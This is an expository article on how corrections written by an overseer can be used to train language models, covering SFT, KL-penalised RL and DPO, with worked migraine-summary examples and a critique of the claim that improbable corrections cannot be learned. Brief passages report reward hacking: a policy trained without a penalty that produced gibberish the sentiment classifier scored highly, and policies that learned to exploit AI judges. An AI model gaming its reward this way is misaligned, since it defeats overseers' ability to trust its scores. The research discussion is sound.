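# Training language models on overseer corrections they would not have written themselves

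## How a correction becomes a training signal

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, developers adjust the model to make its answers more accurate, useful and safe. Much of post-training depends on an overseer, a person or another AI system that judges the model's output. An overseer can score an answer, compare it with another, or comment on it. It can also supply a correction, which is a changed version of the model's own answer that the overseer offers as better.

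A correction carries more information than a score because it shows what a better answer looks like. It can also be harder to train on, because overseers have their own vocabulary and sentence structure, and the model might almost never produce that wording by itself. Many training methods penalise moving away from the model's starting behaviour, so it is disputed whether training can use such a correction, and in what form.

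Large-scale training already uses corrections. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes annotators who chose the better of two answers and then improved it, either by editing the text directly or by prompting the model with feedback to refine its own answer. Part of the resulting data therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first.

### Probabilities of tokens and of whole answers

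A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

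$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $T$ is the answer's length in tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer's tokens before that position. The policy $\pi$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. Their product is 0.009. Their logarithms are −0.69, −1.61, −0.11 and −2.30, which add up to −4.71, the logarithm of 0.009. This total is the answer's log-probability, measured in nats. The more negative it is, the less likely the text. Each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, and a single surprising word can lower it as much as a dozen ordinary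 ones.

### One answer and three replies

Suppose a model summarises a clinical trial in one sentence of about 25 tokens, whose main claim is "the drug cures migraine". The trial found only that patients had fewer days with migraine. An overseer could reply with a minimal edit, a full rewrite or a comment. A minimal edit changes only the faulty words. A full rewrite is a new sentence of similar length in the overseer's own phrasing and structure. A comment names the fault without supplying replacement text. The log-probabilities below are illustrative.

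| Text | Content | Log-probability under the starting model | Likelihood relative to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | "the drug cures migraine" | −30 | 1 |
| Minimal edit | Same sentence, but the drug reduced migraine days | −38 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Full rewrite | Same finding, in the overseer's own sentence | −75 | about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Comment | "overstated: reduced, not cured" | none, since it is not an answer | none |

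Even the model's own answer has a probability of only about one in 10¹³ as an exact string, because there are so many ways to phrase a summary. The gap in log-probability between texts is what matters. The minimal edit is 8 nats less likely than the original, and most of that gap would fall on the few words that changed. The full rewrite is 45 nats less likely than the original, with the gap spread over the whole sentence.

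### Supervised fine-tuning

The most direct use of a correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer treats the corrected text as a target and adjusts the model's parameters to make that text more probable. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

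Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy those parameters produce, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset of prompts and target answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over that dataset. In the migraine case, the loss starts at 38 for the minimal edit and 75 for the full rewrite.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that the sum runs over the target's tokens, with the target's own earlier tokens as context. This matters for unlikely text because the model can receive a training signal about the end of the overseer's sentence without first having to generate its opening. Every token in the supplied text contributes to the parameter update.

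Nothing in the standard SFT formula keeps the model close to where it started. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) notes this and describes an optional variant that penalizes divergence from the starting model. An overseer's comment cannot serve as a target, because a model trained to output "overstated: reduced, not cured" would learn to write criticism where the user wanted a summary.

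### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call this data on-policy because it comes from the model being trained. The overseer's full rewrite comes from another source, so it is off-policy.

The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Where no such check exists, developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts the overseer's judgements. In an early and influential case, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and fitted a reward model to the choices. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for simple matters of style, while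 their summarisation models used 60,000. A correction can be added as another comparison, with the overseer's version ranked above the model's. The policy then trains on its own samples, scored by the reward model, and never on the correction itself.

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model, and the resulting objective became the standard one:

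$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y) \,\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, often the one SFT produced. The term $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the answer's log-probability under the policy in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means the answers come from the policy in training.

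The difference $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Averaged over those answers, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from which the KL penalty takes its name. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $z$, the definition is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{z} P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$. Suppose the reference model gives one answer nearly all its probability and another answer one chance in a billion, while the trained policy splits its probability evenly between them. The divergence is about 9.7 nats with the trained policy first, as in the KL penalty, and about 0.7 with the reference model first. As the second answer becomes even rarer under the reference model, the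 first figure grows without limit while the second hardly changes. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty, whose direction researchers call reverse KL, is large where the new model puts substantial probability on text to which the reference model gives little. SFT corresponds to forward KL, which puts the target data first.

In the migraine example, a policy that always answered the prompt with the full rewrite would diverge from the reference model by exactly 75 nats on that prompt. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty would be 7.5 units of reward. The penalty would be 3.8 units for a policy that always gave the minimal edit and 3.0 for one that always repeated the original sentence. If the reward model scores only accuracy, the edit and the rewrite earn the same reward, so the lower penalty favors the edit. For comparison, in one set of runs with 24-token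 continuations, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the average divergence near 8 nats.

No one can sum over every possible answer, so practical systems estimate the divergence from samples, usually token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, where the reward arrives at the end of the answer and the penalty applies to each token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of coding the penalty and found that only one gave an unbiased gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) when the samples were on-policy. That one subtracts the log-ratio from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. Another widely used version, which adds a different estimate directly to the loss, trained stably but does not optimise the objective above. How firmly a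 system constrains its policy therefore depends on how the penalty is coded as well as on $\beta$.

### Why developers penalise departure

The first reason for the penalty is that reward models make mistakes, and optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that they wrongly score highly. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, rewarding it for story continuations that a sentiment classifier rated as positive. It produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. With a bonus for variety, the output was still gibberish. The classifier had learned from real product reviews, so its scores meant little for text so unlike them. The penalty keeps the policy close enough to the reference model for the reward model's scores to remain informative. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues,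 2023) gives the same reason and adds that the constraint preserves variety, since a policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The second reason is that a model can lose skills it already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models on new tasks and measured how much they declined on old ones. Divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted the decline well. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. They put the starting model first when computing the divergence, the reverse of the order in the KL penalty, so the result supports staying close in general more than it supports this exact formula. Their RL-trained models also declined less than their SFT-trained ones without an explicit penalty, because a model that trains on its own samples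 tends to stay close to where it started.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward. In the mathematics and coding experiments in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), the penalty held back improvement. On coding, where the starting model could already solve nearly every problem given 64 attempts, a stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply limited further gains. A fixed reference model helps preserve the abilities it already has, but is less useful for preserving what the policy learns later.

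Developers therefore differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Lambert describes it as part of most systems for RL from human feedback as of 2026. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports on an open model trained with SFT, then preference training, then RL. It describes dropping the penalty in the RL stage as common practice and reports no instability as a result. Much of that RL used answers that software could check, which leaves less reward-model error to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also left the penalty out by default because they saw no benefit from it. In their experiments, however, AI judges supplied the reward, and several of the trained policies learned to exploit those judges.

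### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to pursue the KL-penalised objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rests on an exact formula for the best policy under that objective, which lets a comparison between two answers act on the policy directly. With $\Delta_\theta(y)$ again standing for the shift in an answer's log-probability from its value under the reference model, the loss is

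$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ now holds prompts with such pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The coefficient $\beta$ has the same role as before. For a correction, $y_w$ is the overseer's version and $y_l$ is what the model wrote. The formula can use a comment only after someone, or the model itself, turns it into a revised answer.

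The loss depends only on how much each text's log-probability has changed from its value under the reference model. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both changes are zero. The loss is therefore 0.69 for both the minimal edit and the full rewrite, even though their log-probabilities differ by 37 nats. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the full rewrite's log-probability from −75 to −65 while the original sentence's stays at −30, the loss falls by more than half, to 0.31. The model is still about 10¹⁵ times more likely to write that the drug cures migraine than to write the overseer's sentence.

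Rafailov and colleagues mainly had in mind pairs that the reference model itself had produced. When the pairs come from another model that is not available, they advise first fitting the reference model to the preferred answers, to reduce the mismatch between the two models. For corrections, this means a round of SFT on the overseer's text before DPO.

### The difficulty with unlikely text

An overseer's sentence can be entirely right and still have a probability of about 3 in 10³³ under the reference model. The KL penalty still applies to it, because the penalty depends on how unlikely a text is, not whether it is wrong. Removing the penalty would not solve the problem for RL, because a model that learns only from its own samples would in practice never generate that sentence and so never be rewarded for it.

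*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that RL under a strong KL constraint mainly reweights the kinds of answer the starting model already gives, though an answer that was rare at first can become frequent if its reward is high. "Rare" could describe the minimal edit, which is one three-thousandth as likely as the original, far more plausibly than the full rewrite. The overseer also may not care about the exact sentence. A model that came to report fewer migraine days in its own words would have learned the correction's point but not its phrasing. Each training method might teach the point, the phrasing, both or neither.

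## What it means for a correction to lie outside the model's range

A language model can in principle write any sentence at all. Its next-token probabilities come from the softmax function, applied to a score $z_v$ that the network computes for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token has some chance of coming next, and every finite answer, including the overseer's full rewrite, has a nonzero probability. Exact zeros appear only when the sampling software discards unlikely tokens before drawing one, as many systems do. This doesn't affect the SFT and DPO losses, which use the policy's full probabilities.

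Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would contain one. "Outside the model's range" therefore has to mean "very improbable". It is hard to decide how improbable a correction must be, and whether to measure the probability of one text or the combined probability of many.

### Why a threshold on whole answers fails

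Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, worked with models that answer questions about images, and had OpenAI's GPT-4V correct the false statements. They call an answer on-policy if

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold and $x$ includes the image. Usually "on-policy" describes where a text came from. Here it describes how probable the text is, so a stranger's sentence can qualify if the model was likely enough to write it. That suits the KL penalty, which takes no account of authorship. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definition in *P²-DPO*.

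Length makes a fixed probability threshold $\epsilon$ unreliable. An ordinary 200-token answer sampled from the model, averaging one nat of surprisal per token, has probability $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. A 20-token remark by someone else, averaging four nats per token, has probability $e^{-80}$, or about $10^{-35}$. The remark's tokens are on average far less probable under the model, yet the whole remark is about $10^{52}$ times more probable than the answer. Any $\epsilon$ low enough to admit the model's own answer therefore also admits the remark.

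One nat per token is fairly high for a tuned model. Wu and colleagues measured average token entropies (the surprise a model expects at each token) of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 on mathematics problems. But even at 0.3 nats per token, the 200-token answer has a probability of only about $10^{-26}$, and reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that in a long text generated by a model, the average surprise per token approaches the average entropy of the distributions the model sampled from. If that entropy stays above some positive level, the probability of the model's own text eventually falls below any fixed $\epsilon$. At one nat per token, it falls below an $\epsilon$ of one in a billion after 21 tokens.

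The threshold sorts texts of equal length correctly, but only because it is then equivalent to a threshold on the average log-probability per token. Although Zhang and colleagues define on-policy text by $\epsilon$, they filtered their training pairs with a per-token measure and with the gap in log-probability between the two answers.

Wu and colleagues avoid the length problem by setting the threshold on the total probability of all correct answers to a question. If this total is $s$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ samples is $1-(1-s)^n$, so when $s$ is one in a thousand, about 63% of batches of 1,000 samples contain a success. For the migraine summary, the total is the probability that the model writes any sentence reporting fewer migraine days. It might be 20%, even though the overseer's particular sentence would almost never appear. *SAGE* (2026) also bases its threshold on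 what a limited number of samples can detect, but it applies the threshold to individual answers, so it still has the length problem.

Another remedy is to divide. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, take texts from a source distribution $\pi$ and ask how often the source finds them at least $N$ times more probable than the model $\hat\pi$ does:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

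A low value means good coverage. The overseer's and the model's probabilities both shrink as the text grows, so much of the effect of length cancels in their ratio. If a 200-token answer has probability $e^{-200}$ under the overseer and $e^{-205}$ under the model, the ratio is only about 150. In the paper's graph-reasoning experiments, the KL divergence after training rose in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage measure did not. But the calculation needs the overseer's probabilities, which an AI overseer may be able to supply and a person cannot.

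### Measures that allow for length

The simplest usable measure is the average surprise per token, $-\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Many papers report its exponential, called perplexity. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) compared a model's own reasoning with GPT-4o's on the same tasks and found that the model's own text typically had much lower perplexity under the starting model.

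An average needs something to compare it with. Mudireddy and colleagues supply a yardstick by computing, at each position in the text, the surprise the model expects (the entropy $H_t$) and its standard deviation $\lambda_t$. A text's distance from the model's own writing is then

$$z = \frac{-\log\pi(y\mid x) - \sum_t H_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \lambda_t^2}}$$

For the migraine texts, suppose that the model expects 1.2 nats at every token, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

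| Text (25 tokens) | Total surprise, nats | Average per token | Deviations above expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 30 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Minimal edit | 38 | 1.52 | 1.1 |
| Full rewrite | 75 | 3.00 | 6.0 |

The minimal edit, unlike the full rewrite, could pass for one of the model's own sentences. In tests on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, text the model had generated stayed within two deviations of the expected value. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT lay several deviations above it, and excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* lay several below because the model had memorised them. These are only a handful of texts, but the theory also predicts that almost all long grammatical texts are less probable than what the model would write, so a long human rewrite will nearly always fail this test, whatever it contains.

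If no one can compute the entropies, an overseer can sample a hundred answers to the same prompt and see where the correction's average falls among theirs.

A small edit barely changes the average surprisal per token of a long answer. An edit that adds 8 nats to a 200-token answer would raise the average by 0.04 nats, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The most surprising token is a better guide here because it shows which word the overseer changed. Its surprisal still needs to be compared with the highest in samples of similar length, since a longer text has more chances to contain a rare word.

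A token can also be surprising for two different reasons. Suppose the overseer's word has a probability of 1%. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a hundred words, any of them would be equally surprising. If it gives one other word 99%, the overseer's word contradicts a firm prediction. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case a confident conflict, as when a model predicts "ball" and has to learn "truncated icosahedron". The paper reports a prominent cluster of such tokens in text from outside sources, whereas tokens in the model's own samples were either probable or came at points where the model spread its probability over many words.

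A token's rank adds information beyond its probability, because an improbable token may still be the model's second choice. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* by fine-tuning five models on mathematical reasoning from eleven others. Average surprise predicted the results with a rank correlation of 0.49. Dividing the tokens' average rank by their average surprise raised the correlation to 0.86. The best training texts were fairly surprising but made of tokens the model ranked near the top. For one 7-billion-parameter model, text at 0.55 nats per token led to 47.6% accuracy, text at 0.65 led to 52.0%, and text at 1.36 led to 42.7%. So the most familiar text isn't necessarily the best to learn from, at least in mathematics, where nearly all of this evidence comes from.

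### Wording, knowledge and reasoning

Measuring how improbable a correction is does not show why the model was unlikely to write it. The overseer may have phrased a familiar point in an unfamiliar way, supplied a fact the model lacks, or taken a reasoning step the model does not find. To help distinguish these cases, researchers can sample many answers without the correction and check whether any makes the same point in other words. They can then put the correction in the prompt and see what the model does with it.

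| What is out of range | Example in the migraine summary | Samples without the correction | Samples with the correction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Sufferers lost fewer days to their headaches" | Some report the same finding in other words | The model restates the finding in its own words |
| Knowledge | A later trial, not mentioned in the prompt, found no benefit | The later trial never appears, except as a guess | The model repeats the fact but can add nothing to it |
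| Reasoning | Many patients left the drug group, so the average mostly covers those it helped | Some give the dropout figures without the inference | The model follows the inference to a more cautious conclusion |

Wording alone can produce large gaps in perplexity. Wu and colleagues measured a small model's perplexity on reasoning written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 competition problems that the small model failed both before and after RL, its perplexity was 1.82 on DeepSeek-R1's text and 8.76 on Claude's. The small model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, so much of the difference probably reflects familiarity with that style rather than the difficulty of the mathematics.

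Missing knowledge is harder to establish, because a model can encode a fact that it never outputs. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse was, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. The paper also trained a simple classifier to judge an answer's correctness from the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced the true answer. If a model doesn't produce a fact in 1,000 samples, that is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the fact.

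A model can copy a correction from its prompt whether or not it already knew the fact, so showing it the correction doesn't reveal whether it knew the fact either. Asking the model to compare the true answer with plausible false ones, or letting it reason before answering, is more informative. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not give directly. Identifying which facts a model lacks is useful because fine-tuning on them can make it more likely to state false ones.

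For reasoning, the second part of the test is the revealing one. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected 334 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They gave the model its own failed solution and a reference solution, and asked it to find the first mistake and write a replacement for that one step. Then they removed the reference and let the model continue from the corrected step. In 32 attempts per problem it solved 80 of the problems at least once, against 29 when it continued from its original mistake. Only 1.56% of the continuations from corrected steps were right, so the step was seldom enough by itself, but for those 80 problems the rest of the solution lay within reach. (The training method they built on such steps is a separate matter.)

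Unaided attempts from the beginning also solved 40 of the 334 problems. A run of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate. At 95% confidence, no successes in 128 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and no successes in 1,000 tries with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

A full rewrite can combine all three kinds. For example, one sentence might add a new fact and the next might make a familiar point in odd phrasing. The test therefore works best on one claim at a time.

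### How training moves the range

Every measure above depends on the model and its stage of training. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated how many next tokens are effectively open to a model as it writes. Tuning a base model to follow instructions and human preferences cut the number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it fell from as many as 12 to 1.2. An overseer's opening phrase that was one of a dozen plausible options for the base model can therefore be unlikely for the tuned one. Unexpected text in the context raised the number again, which helps to explain how a model can use a correction it has just read but would not have written.

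Further training can make a given text more or less likely under the model. Wu and colleagues compared the same small model before and after prolonged RL. On OlympiadBench problems that the model had newly learned to solve, its perplexity on Claude's reasoning fell from 1.65 to 1.38, which over 1,000 tokens raises the text's log-probability by about 179 nats. On AIME problems, perplexity rose from 8.76 to 14.91 for those the model still could not solve, and from 1.70 to 2.12 for those it had lost the ability to solve. Losses were more common than gains. In one comparison, with up to thousands of attempts per question, the trained model solved 48 questions that the original had never solved and failed 175 that the original had solved.

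Ordinary next-token training can have the same effect as RL. Chen and colleagues saw coverage worsen during such training, even as the KL divergence from the training data kept improving.

Developers can also deliberately shift the model's range. Yang, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their model on GPT-4V's corrections before preference training, much as Rafailov and colleagues had advised for text from another source, and then used the fine-tuned model as the new reference model. Without this reset, a correction that the policy has learned to produce often can still be improbable under the reference model, and the KL penalty will keep discouraging it.

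## The argument that such corrections cannot be learned

If a correction has almost no probability under the reference model, Yang, Luo and colleagues argue, then training on the KL-penalised objective can "never" teach it. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training seeks the policy with the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model.
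2. That policy gives each answer its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.
3. The overseer's correction has a reference probability close to zero.
4. Rewards have a limited range, which limits the multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$.
5. The correction's probability therefore stays close to zero.

Yang and colleagues take a shorter route, which they call Fact 1. Suppose the trained policy gives some answer $y$ a positive probability while that answer's reference probability tends to zero. The sum that defines the KL divergence contains the term

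$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

which then grows without limit, and the whole divergence tends to infinity. No finite reward can make up for an infinite penalty. They state the consequence in terms of supports, a distribution's support being the set of answers to which it gives any probability at all. The trained policy's support must lie inside the reference model's, so training cannot teach an answer that lies outside it.

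This is correct when the reference probability is exactly zero. But the reference model gives every finite answer a nonzero probability, so the rule excludes none of them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every option a nonzero probability, so does the best policy under the penalty.

The divergence also grows only with the logarithm of the improbability. If a policy writes the full rewrite of the migraine sentence, which has a log-probability of −75, 1% of the time and otherwise answers as before, the divergence is about 0.7 nats. At a β of 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.07 units of reward. A log-probability of −150 would only about double the penalty. The penalty is still larger than the gain, because a rewrite worth one unit more than the usual answer adds just 0.01 to the average reward when it appears 1% of the time. So "never"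 is too strong, but the penalty can still outweigh the reward, and working out when it does requires the exact optimum.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

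This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator need not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back in gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by adding a Lagrange multiplier and setting the derivative for each answer to zero. *Exponential families from a single KL identity*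 (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Under this formula, no answer's probability can grow by a factor of more than $e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$, because $Z$ is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$. If β is 0.1 and rewards span one unit, the limit is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The full rewrite's probability could rise from about 3 in 10³³ to at most 6 in 10²⁹. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a corresponding limit on the whole policy. If rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy that RL finds diverges from the reference model by at most $2R'/\beta$, which here is 10 nats.

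### What a reward gain buys

No one can compute $Z$, which sums over every possible answer, but it cancels when two answers are compared. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the resulting formula throughout:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

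Suppose a correction earns one unit more reward than the original sentence, which claims that the drug cures migraine. At a β of 0.1, this adds 10 nats to the correction's log-odds, multiplying its odds by about 22,000. The minimal edit started 8 nats behind the original and ends 2 nats ahead, which makes it about seven times as likely as the original. The full rewrite started 45 nats behind and ends 35 behind, so the original is still more than 10¹⁵ times as likely. For the rewrite to become as likely as the original, its reward would have to be higher by β times the initial gap, or 4.5 units.

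GX-Chen and colleagues checked this crossover rule in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The rule predicted that the policy would switch to the less likely answer once β fell below 0.132, and the switch happened between β values of 0.15 and 0.10.

The outcome for the rewrite therefore depends heavily on β:

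| β | Nats added by a gain of 1 | Minimal edit against the original | Full rewrite against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 ahead | 35 behind |
| 0.04 | 25 | 17 ahead | 20 behind |
| 0.02 | 50 | 42 ahead | 5 ahead |
| 0.01 | 100 | 92 ahead | 55 ahead |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 may therefore be a much weaker constraint in one system than in another.

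### How large the gain can be

In RL, a limited range of rewards is a fair assumption, because developers routinely clip or normalise them, as Song and colleagues note. DPO has no separate reward to clip. It assumes that the probability of the overseer preferring one answer to another is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, so the preferences themselves imply the size of the gain:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

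where $p$ is how often the overseer would prefer the first answer. A gain of 1 means preferring the correction only 73% of the time. The 4.5 units that the full rewrite needs correspond to 98.9%. An overseer who has just rewritten a false sentence would presumably choose the rewrite over the original nearly every time. If the overseer would always choose it, the implied gain is infinite. Song and colleagues treat certain preferences as an unrealistic assumption, but a dataset of corrections usually contains each pair once, with the overseer's version as the winner, and nothing in such data suggests that the preference could go the other way. For DPO on corrections, the limited range of rewards is the weakest premise in the argument.

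Yang and colleagues' second argument concerns how DPO trains. The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is how far the correction's log-probability has risen relative to the original's since training began. They say that one update can increase $m$ enough to drive this weight towards zero, long before the model would write the correction itself. At a β of 0.1, though, the weight shrinks slowly, and it is still about 2% of its starting value when the correction has closed the full 45-nat gap. The argument is stronger for long answers. If the gap were 200 nats, the weight would fall to around a hundred-millionth of its starting value before the two texts became equally likely.

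### DPO applies the penalty only through its pairs

DPO can miss the closed-form optimum it is meant to find. Song and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers, where the reference model gives only the first two, so the training data never include the third. At a β of 0.1, a DPO policy can match the true rewards of the first two answers to within 0.01 and still put nearly 10% of its probability on the third, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. The DPO loss does not discourage this, because it contains only the answers in the training pairs.

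They saw a milder version in practice. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on a summarisation task ended up 44.9 nats from its reference model. When they added a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy, the distance fell to 27.1 nats and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42% to 46%. A model twice the size showed the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues say that only DPO has trouble with unlikely corrections, since RL trains on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues' results on the penalty point the other way, because RL with a limited reward range has a guaranteed limit on how far the policy can move, and DPO has no such limit. Yang and colleagues did find that DPO worked much better after a round of SFT on GPT-4V's corrections, but slow learning from unlikely text would explain that as well as an inability to learn from it would.

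### How strong a penalty works best

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at several values of β, using about 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They measured each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with its own. They also checked how often each model assigned a higher probability to the better answer in a held-out pair than to the worse one.

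| β | Win rate, Mistral | Win rate, Tulu 2 | Better answer more probable, Mistral | Better answer more probable, Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | output degenerated | 70.4% | 68.0% |

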